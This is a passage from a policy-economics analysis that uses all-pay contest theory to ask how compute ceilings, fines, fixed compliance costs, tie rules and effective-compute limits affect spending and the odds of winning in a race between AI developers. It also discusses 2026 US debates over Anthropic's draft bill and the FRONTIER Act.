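When a limit is enforced by a fine, the leader can still outspend the laggard, which it can't do under a rigid cap, so the laggard still holds back. Each contestant in effect chooses how much to spend in total, including any penalty. Because both face the same penalty schedule, the one that spends more in total also has the higher effort.

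Fines do reduce the effort itself. Suppose the government fines the developers with prizes of $40 billion and $20 billion one dollar for each dollar of compute above $9 billion. The leader's outlay still averages $10 billion and the laggard's $5 billion, and the leader still wins 75% of the time. But by the formulas, only $12.7 billion of the combined $15 billion goes to compute, and the other $2.3 billion goes to fines. This should suit a government that wants less training and doesn't care who wins. Compute falls modestly, with no risk of the increase that a badly chosen ceiling can cause, and the government collects money it can spend elsewhere.

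In their 2006 reply, Che and Gale accept the result and ask what happens when one contestant has lower costs than the other. They first consider a contestant that is better at raising money. A fine still doesn't change the expected total cost, because the better fund-raiser also raises the money for the fine more easily and so keeps its advantage.

A non-monetary penalty, such as prison, has a different effect. Che and Gale assume that it is equally bad for both contestants, so it adds the same amount to each one's costs and reduces the relative advantage of the contestant with lower costs. This makes the contest more even, and Che and Gale prove that expected total cost, including the penalty, rises. They prove the same for a cap that affects only the stronger contestant and pushes it towards uncapped inputs.

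A compute fine can belong to either case, depending on where the leader's advantage comes from. If the leader borrows more cheaply than the laggard, the fine is neutral. If the leader instead gets its chips more cheaply, and both developers pay the same fine for each FLOP above the threshold, the fine adds equal amounts to unequal costs, as Che and Gale's prison term does.

For example, suppose winning is worth $20 billion to each developer, and the leader pays half what the laggard pays for the same compute. Without a limit, their expected costs total $10 billion and the leader wins 75% of the time. Now suppose a threshold is set at the amount of compute the laggard can buy for $9 billion, and a developer that exceeds it is fined $1 billion for each additional $1 billion of compute, measured at the laggard's price. By Che and Gale's formulas, expected total cost rises to $12.75 billion and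 the leader's chance of winning falls to 65%. The two developers together use about 4% less compute than without the limit, but the laggard uses 17% more.

Fines that grow with a company's turnover, as the European ones do, also tend to raise total cost if the leader is the larger company. Che and Gale show that total cost rises whenever a change raises the leader's cost more than the laggard's at every level of effort but still leaves the leader ahead.

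### A fixed cost for crossing

The duties in the AI Act and SB 53 do not grow with each FLOP beyond the threshold, so they are closer to a notch than to the gradual penalties that Kaplan and Wettstein study. The following calculation is based on the all-pay contest and is not a published result. It assumes prizes of $40 billion and $20 billion and a threshold at $9 billion of spending. Any developer that spends more than that pays the same fixed cost K, no matter how much more it spends.

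Under a rigid cap, both developers would spend exactly $9 billion, with expected profits of $11 billion for the leader and $1 billion for the laggard. If the leader spent slightly more, it would win for certain and make $31 billion minus K, so it stays at the threshold only if K is at least $20 billion, half its prize. The laggard would make $11 billion minus K by crossing, so a K of $10 billion is enough to keep it there. If K is between $10 billion and $20 billion, only the leader gains by crossing the threshold to break the tie.

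The threshold therefore acts as a ceiling only if crossing it costs at least $20 billion. The table gives the equilibrium for several values of K, with money in billions of dollars.

| Cost of crossing (K) | Average total spending on compute | Average crossing costs paid | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 14.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 5 | 12.75 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 12 | 14.4 | 1.2 | 73% |
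| 15 | 15.75 | 1.5 | 66% |
| More than 20 | 18 | 0 | 50% |

For K up to $9 billion, the result matches Kaplan and Wettstein's, even though the cost now jumps. Total spending stays at $15 billion and the odds don't change, but part of the money goes to crossing the limit instead of to compute.

When the cost of crossing, K, is $12 billion, the laggard never crosses, since it would pay $21 billion for a $20 billion prize. It spends $9 billion 60% of the time and otherwise stays out. The leader spends $9 billion 90% of the time and crosses the rest of the time. If the leader never crossed, the laggard could profitably match it every time, which would make crossing profitable for the leader. A regulator that kept raising K to reduce training would succeed at first, but once K passed about $13.3 billion, the two developers would spend more on compute than they would with no threshold.

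Competition also puts the gap in spending below the threshold, whereas Kleven and Waseem's analysis predicts one above it. With K at $1 billion, the leader spends exactly $9 billion, the threshold amount, a tenth of the time, but neither developer ever spends between $8 billion and $9 billion. Spending just under the threshold saves almost nothing and loses to a rival that stopped at it. Spending just over it beats that rival, which is worth the $1 billion. A test that looked only for missing models above the threshold could therefore overlook this response.

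A much smaller K is enough if spending more only improves the chance of winning. In the lottery version of the contest, the leader would spend $8.9 billion without a limit. K has to be about $0.9 billion to hold it at a $6 billion threshold, compared with $20 billion in the all-pay contest. The leader gives up much less by stopping at the threshold because breaking a tie no longer doubles its chances. AI is more like the lottery in this respect, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. Even so, a cost of $25 million would hold the leader only if the threshold were about $8.4 billion or higher, which is only slightly below what it would spend without a limit.

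The maximum penalties in California and New York are far smaller than any of these amounts. California's $1 million per violation is one twenty-thousandth of $20 billion, and New York's $3 million is not much closer. The European fine could matter more, but 3% of turnover reaches $20 billion only if a company's turnover is about $667 billion, and very few companies are that large. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, about enough to hold the leader to the cap in the lottery example.

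These comparisons also overstate K, because the fines are for neglecting the duties, not for large training runs. A developer that crosses the threshold and complies pays only for compliance. Compliance would have to cost hundreds of millions of dollars to affect a contest of this size, and the necessary evaluations, reports and staff are unlikely to cost that much.

Delay could burden developers more than reporting or fines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company would delay the main training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him as calling the delay very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that made developers wait six weeks for permission to cross a threshold could therefore remove a good part of the leading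 company's advantage. The European, Californian and New York laws don't require developers to wait for approval.

A power to block finished models would also deter the leader and the laggard equally, whereas a much smaller fixed cost is enough to stop the laggard than the leader. Suppose a developer that crosses the $9 billion threshold risks having its model blocked and losing the prize. Both developers stay at the threshold if that risk is above 50%, because what each stands to lose is proportional to its own prize.

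### The dispute over a federal threshold

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises an October 2026 Politico report that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The bill would require developers to test their frontier models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model threatened to cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in the near future. The threat would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Crossing a compute threshold would therefore not by itself put a developer at much risk of having a model halted.

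David Sacks, the chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, had already objected to such rules. In a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary, and to stop pretending that they needed evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier."

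When the draft bill appeared, David Sacks criticized its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post shown in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." He repeated the criticism on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* paraphrases him as saying that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use, and that well-funded companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

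The arithmetic supports him if compute is the only test. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million in compute, so duties costing $25 million would more than triple the total. The same duties would add about 5% to the $490 million cost of a model like Grok 4.

Anthropic says it drew the bill from its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published three months before Sacks's first post. The framework covers a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic likewise writes that the rules should apply only to companies of that size. For these companies, $25 million is at most 5% of AI revenue or 2.5% of research spending, depending on which threshold they meet. A start-up below both amounts would owe nothing,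 however large its model.

Sacks's complaint therefore depends heavily on whether the bill keeps the framework's money test. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language, in a reply quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, also ties the bill to the framework, but it attributes the money test only to the framework.

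The word "eventually" in Sacks's post is harder to answer. A company can grow past $500 million in revenue without getting closer to the frontier, and a threshold fixed in FLOP covers more models each year. The framework addresses this with a government review of the criteria at least once a year. It also says that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a test of what a model can do might be better. If they do, that would be a reason to keep the threshold low, since a model trained with far less compute than frontier models could still be dangerous.

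A rival bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored in the House by Representative Jay Obernolte, has a higher starting threshold and more tiers. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about the bill, every developer above 10^26 FLOP would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Revenue and development spending would then determine which developers also need a published safety framework and an annual audit, and which need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. Roughly five companies would be in the top tier. The post welcomes the spending test because an earlier draft considered only revenue, which would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations under the bill.

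Several small steps distort decisions less than one large one, but each is still a notch. Under Anthropic's framework, a company with $499 million in AI revenue and large enough models would take on all $25 million worth of duties if it earned another $2 million. It therefore has a reason to postpone that growth or to earn the extra revenue through a separate company, unless the law counts the two together, as SB 53 does with affiliates.

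Most of the criticism that Anthropic answered came from people who thought the bill was too weak. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objects that the bill would override important state laws and offer little enforcement in return. He also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who calls it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would revise it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the new majority's work on AI will look like.

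In the contest model, the level of the threshold matters little to developers that could win the race. With prizes of $40 billion and $20 billion, a $25 million cost of crossing a 10^25 FLOP threshold lowers the laggard's probability of crossing by less than 0.1 percentage points. The cost would matter to companies with much less to gain, but a law can exempt most of them with a revenue or spending test.

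## What decides the race when every developer trains at the limit

When two developers both train at a ceiling, neither can win by using more compute. In a contest model, the tie rule then decides who gets the prize. Che and Gale assumed a coin toss, but customers, officials or differences in research quality would break a tie between AI developers, and any of these could favour one side. Even a small bias in the tie rule changes whether a ceiling raises total spending.

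### Changing the tie rule

Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, keeps Che and Gale's model but lets the leader's chance of winning a tie take any value. In the earlier example, the prize is worth $40 billion to the leader and $20 billion to the laggard, and the cap is $9 billion. Each developer is willing to match the other at the cap if its chance of winning a tie, multiplied by the value of its prize, exceeds $9 billion. The leader therefore needs a chance above 22.5%, and the laggard needs one above 45%. Both spend the full $9 billion whenever the leader wins between 22.5% and 55% of ties.

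If the leader wins 60% of ties, the laggard's 40% chance is worth $8 billion, less than the cap. By Szech's formulas, the laggard then stays out about 65% of the time. Total spending is $11.1 billion, compared with $18 billion under a coin toss and $15 billion without a cap. If the leader wins more than 62.5% of ties, no cap can raise total spending in this contest.

In the extreme case where the leader wins every tie, Szech shows that any binding cap lowers total spending. The leader can secure the prize by spending exactly the cap, so the laggard no longer spends the larger amounts it otherwise might, and it stays out of the race more often.

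Szech mainly asks how to get the most spending out of the two rivals, as the organiser of a sports competition might want to. Spending is highest with a looser cap than Che and Gale's and a tie rule that favours the weaker side. With these prizes, the cap is $13.3 billion, the leader wins a third of ties, and total spending is $26.7 billion. If a coin toss settles ties, even the best cap gives only $20 billion. A government that wants less racing should therefore be wary of combining a loose cap with help for the weaker developer, for example by reserving public contracts for challengers whenever the models are equally good.

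### A head start for one side

A tie rule matters only when both sides make equal effort, but a developer with loyal customers can win even with a slightly worse model. Pastine and Pastine (2009) study this kind of advantage in *Politician preferences, law-abiding lobbyists and caps on political contributions*. In their model, a politician already prefers one lobbyist's policy, so the other lobbyist wins only by outspending the favoured one by more than a fixed amount.

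Suppose the favoured side has a $2 billion head start and spending is capped at $9 billion. The favoured side can win for certain by spending slightly more than $7 billion, because its rival cannot spend more than $9 billion. The cap therefore restrains only the rival. Pastine and Pastine prove that tightening a binding cap always improves the favoured side's chances and lowers expected total spending, however small the head start. Introducing a cap can raise expected total spending only if the favoured side is the weaker one and its head start is no larger than the difference between the prizes.

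The table applies both papers' formulas to the $9 billion cap, with money in billions of dollars.

| What breaks the tie | Total without a cap | Total with the cap | Leader's chance of winning with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| Leader wins 60% of ties | 15 | 11.1 | 86% |
| Leader wins every tie | 15 | 8 | 95% |
| Laggard wins every tie | 15 | 10 | 5% |
| Leader has a $2 billion head start | 13.1 | 6 | 95% |
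| Laggard has a $2 billion head start | 17 | 8 | 5% |

When the laggard has the head start, a looser cap of just below $22 billion raises total spending from $17 billion to $26 billion and cuts the leader's chance of winning from 75% to 30%. Any cap between about $16 billion and $22 billion raises total spending in this case, while under a coin toss, caps between $7.5 billion and $10 billion do so.

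In AI, a head start could come from existing customers, control over distribution or government favour. Businesses that have built their software around one developer's model will not switch for a slightly better one. A company that makes phones or office software can put its own model in front of users who never compare it with another. A government may buy from a domestic firm even if a foreign model is better.

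Pastine and Pastine discuss a close parallel in limits on election spending. If loyal voters ignore advertising and only swing voters respond to it, the party with fewer loyal voters must spend more to win. A spending limit may then protect the larger party, although people often defend such limits as helping smaller ones. A compute ceiling could likewise protect the developer with the most loyal customers, since a challenger could no longer win them over by training a much larger model.

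If the head start is larger than the ceiling, the challenger cannot overcome it with compute, so in the model neither side spends anything. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a head start worth more than about $1 billion of compute would decide the race before either developer trained anything.

The directions of the effects in the table are more reliable than their sizes. Under the $9 billion cap, a head start of a single dollar for the leader would lower total spending from $18 billion to about $8 billion. In a contest more like a lottery, such a small advantage would have almost no effect. Pastine and Pastine also assume that both sides know the exact size of the head start, but developers can only estimate it.

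In this result, the favoured side never reaches the cap, and the other side almost never does. A training-compute ceiling may therefore have had an effect even if few models were trained exactly at it.

### A laboratory test of caps and tie rules

Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, tested these predictions on 240 people at the University of Bonn, mostly undergraduates. Each person played 40 rounds of an all-pay contest against changing opponents, 20 as the stronger player and 20 as the weaker. Winning a round was worth 180 units of an experimental currency to the stronger player and 60 to the weaker. Participants received money for four rounds chosen at random.

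The experiment had five versions, each with 48 participants. The table gives the average bids that theory predicts and the average bids players made in the second half of their time in each role, after they had had a chance to learn.

| Cap | Stronger player's chance in a tie | Stronger player's bid (predicted / observed) | Weaker player's bid (predicted / observed) | Total (predicted / observed) |
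|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, too high to matter | 1/2 | 30 / 33.3 | 10 / 12.4 | 40 / 45.7 |
| 29 | 1/2 | 29 / 25.2 | 29 / 20.2 | 58 / 45.4 |
| 53 | 1/2 | 30 / 35.2 | 10 / 17.5 | 40 / 52.8 |
| 53 | 1/6 | 33.3 / 25.7 | 47 / 26.1 | 80.3 / 51.9 |
| 53 | 0 | 23.4 / 27 | 45.2 / 31.2 | 68.6 / 58.2 |

The strict cap of 29 raised the weaker player's average bid from 12.4 to 20.2, as Che and Gale's theory predicts. But the stronger player's average bid fell from 33.3 to 25.2, so the total stayed about the same. Under the cap of 53, breaking ties in the weaker player's favour also raised that player's bids, though by much less than predicted, and lowered the stronger player's.

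Llorente-Saguer and colleagues conclude that no policy raised the total by a statistically significant amount, but their pairwise tests show one exception. When the weaker player won every tie, the total was 58.2, significantly more than the 45.7 without an effective cap (p = 0.006).

Much of the gap between theory and behaviour came from players who gave up and bid zero. Under the cap of 29, both players should always bid 29, but the weaker players bid zero 22% of the time. Some stronger players also bid zero, though a small bid would have earned them more on average. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues explain this with a theory in which people think only a few steps ahead about what their opponent will do. Players also reacted to the previous round instead of choosing at random.

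The strict cap made the predicted increase hard to confirm. In theory both players bid the maximum, so any mistake lowers the total. The statistical tests also had only six independent groups per version, so they could easily miss a moderate effect. Companies with billions of dollars at stake may calculate more carefully than students playing for a few euros. Still, the results give stronger support to the prediction that a cap makes a laggard try harder than to the prediction that it raises total effort. The experiment did not include a tie rule that favours the stronger player, which would most closely match a leader with loyal customers.

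### The inputs a training ceiling leaves free

Models trained with equal compute may still differ in quality, so customers do not have to choose between them based on loyalty. A training ceiling does not limit the quality of a developer's data, the skill of its researchers, the number of experiments they run, the amount of computation the finished model uses, or the product the developer builds around it.

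*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that greater training compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. Across models generally, company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences in performance. These effects include better datasets, fine-tuning, engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers, so the estimate does not separate data from talent.

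The first figure depends on how much compute varied, and compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in the study's data. It therefore doesn't show that little would be left to compete over under a ceiling. Among developers who all train at the same ceiling, compute explains none of the remaining differences, so factors that now seem minor decide their ranking. However, customers would choose between models that are closer together than today's, which leaves more room for loyalty and distribution to settle the outcome.

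Developers that train at the same limit can still get different results from post-training, the further training that turns a model's general knowledge into useful behaviour. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared about 7,000 versions of mostly open-weight models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed after post-training. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, the estimate is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 56% on a broad test of knowledge.

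On the knowledge test, models without post-training already score close to the best for their compute. In mathematics and instruction following, they score far below the best, so a developer with better post-training can gain a lot there without a larger initial run. Zhang and colleagues also compared successive periods up to March 2025 and found that the best scores at a given amount of compute were stable on four of the six tests but kept rising in mathematics. A new training method could exceed these scores, which are only the best among the models they observed.

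Most of the main rules count post-training compute. The recitals of the EU AI Act include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute. California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. New York's law follows California's closely and probably counts the same things. Aguirre's proposed ceiling also counts post-training. Under such rules, post-training uses up part of a developer's compute allowance, but a developer can still gain an advantage by dividing that allowance more skilfully between pre-training and post-training. A rule that counted only pre-training would put no limit on post-training compute.

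Experiments are different because a ceiling on each model does not limit how many models a developer trains. With enough chips for 10^28 FLOP a year, a developer under a 10^27 ceiling could carry out a thousand experiments of 9×10^24 FLOP each and still have enough compute for one run at the ceiling. A rival with a tenth of the chips would have to give up its full-size run to do any experiments that year. The value of this advantage is hard to measure, since experiments improve the final model only through the methods they uncover.

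Developers can also improve a finished model's results by using more computation when it runs. The model can generate many answers and pick the best, or reason for longer before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work by Snell and colleagues in which small models that used such computation well beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks. But *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which analyses a simplified mathematical model, finds that extra computation at the time of use beats extra training only when the task is easy enough and the system can judge its answers well.

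These findings fit together if computation after training helps models of middling skill most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that more attempts add little for a weak model, which mostly repeats its failures, or for a strong one, which has already solved the problem. A model of middling skill sometimes finds a correct line of reasoning, so more attempts help it a great deal. A very low cap on training compute could therefore also limit how much later computation helps on hard tasks.

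Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that neither the European threshold nor the rescinded American one attaches duties to computation at the time of use. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough computation during use. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a developer could stay below a training threshold and still offer a comparable system.

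Products can add capability as well as attract customers. One example is a harness, a program that calls a model many times and keeps track of its progress between calls. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) found that small models in simple harnesses did significantly better than models trained to imitate the model and harness together. The paper also proves, assuming a widely believed conjecture in computer science, that a single pass through a model of fixed depth cannot reproduce everything a harness can compute. If this carries over to large models, a rival could not catch up with a developer that has a better harness by training on that harness's output.

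### When a ceiling moves the race into research

A developer that reaches the compute ceiling can put its money into these other inputs. Che and Gale analysed this kind of diversion in their 2006 reply to Kaplan and Wettstein. In their model, lobbyists compete with both money and personal effort, and each chooses the most efficient mix. The stronger lobbyist is relatively better at raising money, so it relies on money more. A cap that limits only the stronger lobbyist's spending forces it to replace some money with effort, which is less efficient for it.

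The weaker lobbyist's costs stay the same, so its disadvantage shrinks and it competes harder. Che and Gale prove that expected total cost rises.

The same reasoning applies to a leader rich in chips and a laggard that relies more on talent. The following example applies Che and Gale's formulas to invented prices. Each developer values winning at $20 billion. Effort is the square root of the product of compute and research, so either input can partly replace the other. A unit of research costs both developers $1 billion. A unit of compute costs the laggard $1 billion but the leader only $250 million. For the same effort, the leader uses twice as much compute as the laggard and half as much research.

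Without a ceiling, the leader would use up to 20 units of compute and the laggard up to 10. Their expected costs total $10 billion, and the leader has a 75% chance of winning. A ceiling of 10 units restrains only the leader, whose chance of winning falls to 65%, and it raises the total expected cost to $12.5 billion. Together, the two developers use 12% less compute but do 42% more research.

Tightening the ceiling further makes the race even more expensive. At 4 units, the ceiling restrains both developers, and total cost reaches $17 billion. As the ceiling approaches zero, total cost approaches $20 billion, because the developers compete almost entirely through research, in which neither has an advantage. A strict enough ceiling always lowered total spending when compute was the only input, but it may lower only the spending on compute when there is a second input that nobody limits.

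What decides the race at the limit depends on how well research can replace compute. If a model needed the two in fixed proportions, more research would be useless at the limit, and the results for a single input would apply again. Evidence from *Secret Sauce* suggests that compute has been hard to replace at the frontier. But Zhang and colleagues found that mathematics scores rose at fixed compute, which suggests that better methods can replace some of it, at least in mathematics.

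The conclusion reverses if the leader has more talent. Suppose a unit of research costs the leader $250 million and a unit of compute costs either developer $1 billion. A ceiling of 5 units of compute now restrains only the laggard, which relies more on compute. The ceiling lowers the expected total cost from $10 billion to $8.7 billion and raises the leader's chance of winning from 75% to 80%.

A ceiling could also fail to help a talent-rich laggard if it made talent more expensive. A leader with money it can no longer spend on training would offer researchers higher salaries, which would do the most harm to the developer that relies on researchers most. The leader could also still use its spare chips for experiments and for serving its finished model. If extra computation when the model is used can make up for much of the lost training, the ceiling leaves most of a chip-rich leader's advantage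 in place.

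## Limits on raw compute, effective compute and research share

Better methods raise a developer's algorithmic efficiency, the capability it gets from a given amount of training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that efficiency relative to a reference method. A developer that trains with 10^26 FLOP and is twice as efficient as the reference has 2×10^26 FLOP of effective compute. A government could limit raw compute, effective compute, or the share of a developer's chips that goes to research. When one developer has better methods or more chips, the type of limit can determine whether developers compete on equal terms.

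### A leader with better methods

Suppose again that winning is worth $40 billion to the leader and $20 billion to the laggard, but that the leader now gets twice as much effective compute from the same amount of compute. Both pay the same price for compute, so one unit of effective compute costs the laggard $1 billion and the leader $500 million. Whoever has the larger amount of effective compute wins. The spending and odds for this example are calculated here from published theorems.

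Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, shows how to calculate expected profits when rivals pay different amounts for the same score. A contestant's reach is the highest score it could pay for without losing money if it were sure to win. Siegel proves that the contestant with the lower reach expects no profit, while the other expects the profit it would make by winning with a score equal to its rival's reach. Here the laggard's reach is 20 units and the leader's is 80, so the laggard expects no profit. The leader would pay $10 billion for 20 units, so it expects a profit of $30 billion.

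These profits determine how much each side spends:

- The laggard must break even at any score s it might choose. Its prize of $20 billion, multiplied by the chance that the leader scores less than s, must therefore equal s billion dollars. That chance is s/20, so the leader's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. The leader averages 10 units, which cost it $5 billion.
- The leader must make $30 billion at any score it might choose. This requires the laggard to score below s with probability 3/4 + s/80. The laggard stays out 75% of the time and otherwise picks a score between 0 and 20, all equally likely. Its average spending is $2.5 billion.
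- Since the laggard breaks even, its chance of winning multiplied by $20 billion equals its average spending. Its chance is 12.5%.

An efficiency advantage can add to a head start, such as one from loyal customers. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) restates a known formula for rivals who both value winning at u. The favoured side expects a profit of u(1 − q) + p, where q is the weight of its rival's effort relative to its own and p is its head start. If the prize is $20 billion, a developer twice as efficient as its rival (q = 0.5) expects a profit of $10 billion, and a head start worth $2 billion raises this to $12 billion.

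### A limit on raw compute

Suppose neither developer may use more than $9 billion of compute, about 9×10^27 FLOP at the 2025 price. Pastine and Pastine (2011), in *All-Pay Contests with Constraints*, extend Siegel's method to contestants who face limits, and point out that an equal limit on effort need not be an equal limit on scores. Under the $9 billion limit, the laggard can reach a score of 9 units and the leader 18, so the leader can spend just over $4.5 billion and beat any score the laggard can reach.

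By their theorem, the leader expects a profit of $35.5 billion and the laggard expects none. The same reasoning as before then gives the spending:

- The laggard breaks even only if the leader scores below s with probability s/20, for any s under 9. The leader therefore spends less than $4.5 billion 45% of the time, averaging $2.25 billion. The other 55% of the time it spends just over $4.5 billion. Its overall average is about $3.5 billion.
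- The leader makes $35.5 billion at each score only if the laggard scores below s with probability 0.8875 + s/80. The laggard stays out almost 89% of the time and averages about $0.5 billion.
- The laggard's chance of winning is $0.5 billion divided by $20 billion, or about 2.5%.

The limit applies equally to both developers, but it makes the race less even. It also lowers total spending from $7.5 billion to $4 billion. For a limit of L billion dollars, where L is below 20, the leader spends L/2 − L²/80 on average and the laggard L²/160. The total is L/2 − L²/160, so a stricter raw limit always reduces spending here.

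This law raises the leader's expected profit by $5.5 billion, so the leader has a reason to support it. Pastine and Pastine prove that, in contests of this kind, only the weaker side's limit affects anyone's expected profit. The leader's limit does not matter as long as the leader can still outdo the laggard. A later version, *Equilibrium existence and expected payoffs in all-pay auctions with constraints* (Pastine and Pastine, 2023), proves that such contests have an equilibrium.

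### A limit on effective compute

Reaching a limit of 9 units of effective compute costs the laggard $9 billion and the leader $4.5 billion. Because the limit gives both the same maximum score, Pastine and Pastine's profit formula does not apply, but Che and Gale's reasoning about a common cap does.

If a coin toss decides ties, both developers go to the limit for the same reasons as under the $9 billion spending cap. The laggard again expects to make $1 billion. The leader expects to make $15.5 billion, because its even chance of winning is worth $20 billion and it pays only $4.5 billion. Total spending is $13.5 billion.

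The table compares the limits, with money in billions of dollars. It includes a raw limit of $4.5 billion because that would cap the leader's model at 9 units, as the effective-compute limit does.

| Limit | Leader's average spending | Laggard's average spending | Total | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 87.5% | 30 |
| $9 billion of raw compute | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 97.5% | 35.5 |
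| $4.5 billion of raw compute | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 99.4% | 37.75 |
| 9 units of effective compute | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 50% | 15.5 |

In this example, any effective-compute limit between 5 and 10 units raises total spending. If the limit is below 5 units, both developers still reach it, but together they spend less than they would without a limit.

An effective-compute limit removes the leader's advantage in winning, but it still rewards better methods, because the leader pays half as much as the laggard to reach the limit. It also leaves room for methods that are safer but less efficient. A developer that adopted a method one-tenth as efficient could make up the difference by using ten times the compute. Under a raw limit, a developer already at the maximum that did the same would lose nine-tenths of its effective compute and could not add more compute to make up for it.

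The contrast is weaker when more effort improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In this lottery version of the contest, the leader spends $6.4 billion without a limit, the laggard spends $3.2 billion, and the leader wins 80% of the time. With a raw limit of $4 billion, both spend $4 billion and the leader's chance falls to 67%. With an effective-compute limit of 4 units, the leader spends $2 billion, the laggard spends $4 billion, and the odds are even. Both limits lower total spending and narrow the leader's advantage, but only the effective-compute limit removes it. Since the AI race is closer to the lottery, the increase to $13.5 billion is less likely in practice than this difference in odds.

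### When the developer with the smaller prize has better methods

If the developer with the $20 billion prize is twice as efficient as the other, its better methods exactly make up for its smaller prize. Without a limit, each developer could afford up to 40 units, and each wins half the time. The developer with the larger prize spends $20 billion on average, and the efficient one spends $10 billion.

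A raw-compute limit of $9 billion ends this balance. The efficient developer can beat its rival's best model by spending just over $4.5 billion, and it wins 97.5% of the time. Total spending drops from $30 billion to $5 billion. An effective-compute limit of 9 units would instead keep the odds even and cut total spending to $13.5 billion.

Even if the efficiency advantage were only 1.5 times, the developer with the larger prize would win 62.5% of the time without a limit and about 3% of the time under the $9 billion raw limit. A raw limit therefore removes the benefit of being willing to spend more, and the developer with the better methods becomes the favourite.

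### How much efficiency differs

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson estimate efficiency differences using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculate each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it was trained on. They then relate compute to the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, allowing for its release date and developer.

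By one estimate, ten times more compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. If one developer's models do better than another's by this amount at equal compute, the first developer is ten times as efficient. More generally, a developer with an advantage of d in log-odds at equal compute is 10^(d/0.79) times as efficient.

The table gives efficiency relative to small developers. The ranges are rough 95% intervals calculated here from the published standard errors, and they don't include uncertainty in the 0.79.

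| Developer | Estimated efficiency | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The ranges for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are too wide to rank the three companies. The compute figures for large closed models are also estimates from outside the companies. Microsoft's range is much narrower, but its lead may not carry over to larger models. Mertens and colleagues find weak evidence that developers of smaller models tend to be more efficient, and suggest that smaller models may be easier to experiment with and improve.

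A separate estimate for the larger half of the major developers' models is more relevant to who would win at a high limit. Its coefficients imply that OpenAI was about 1.7 times as efficient as Anthropic and about four times as efficient as DeepSeek, again with wide margins of error. The twofold gap in the example is therefore plausible.

Efficiency also varies greatly within a single company. After allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. So a regulator could not simply multiply each developer's FLOP by a single efficiency number.

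These results exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the data stop in March 2025. Without published compute figures, similar estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 would be guesses. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the largest investors in compute to develop proprietary methods as well, because they employ many talented researchers. If so, the leader in compute will usually also use it more efficiently than its rivals.

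### Measuring effective compute

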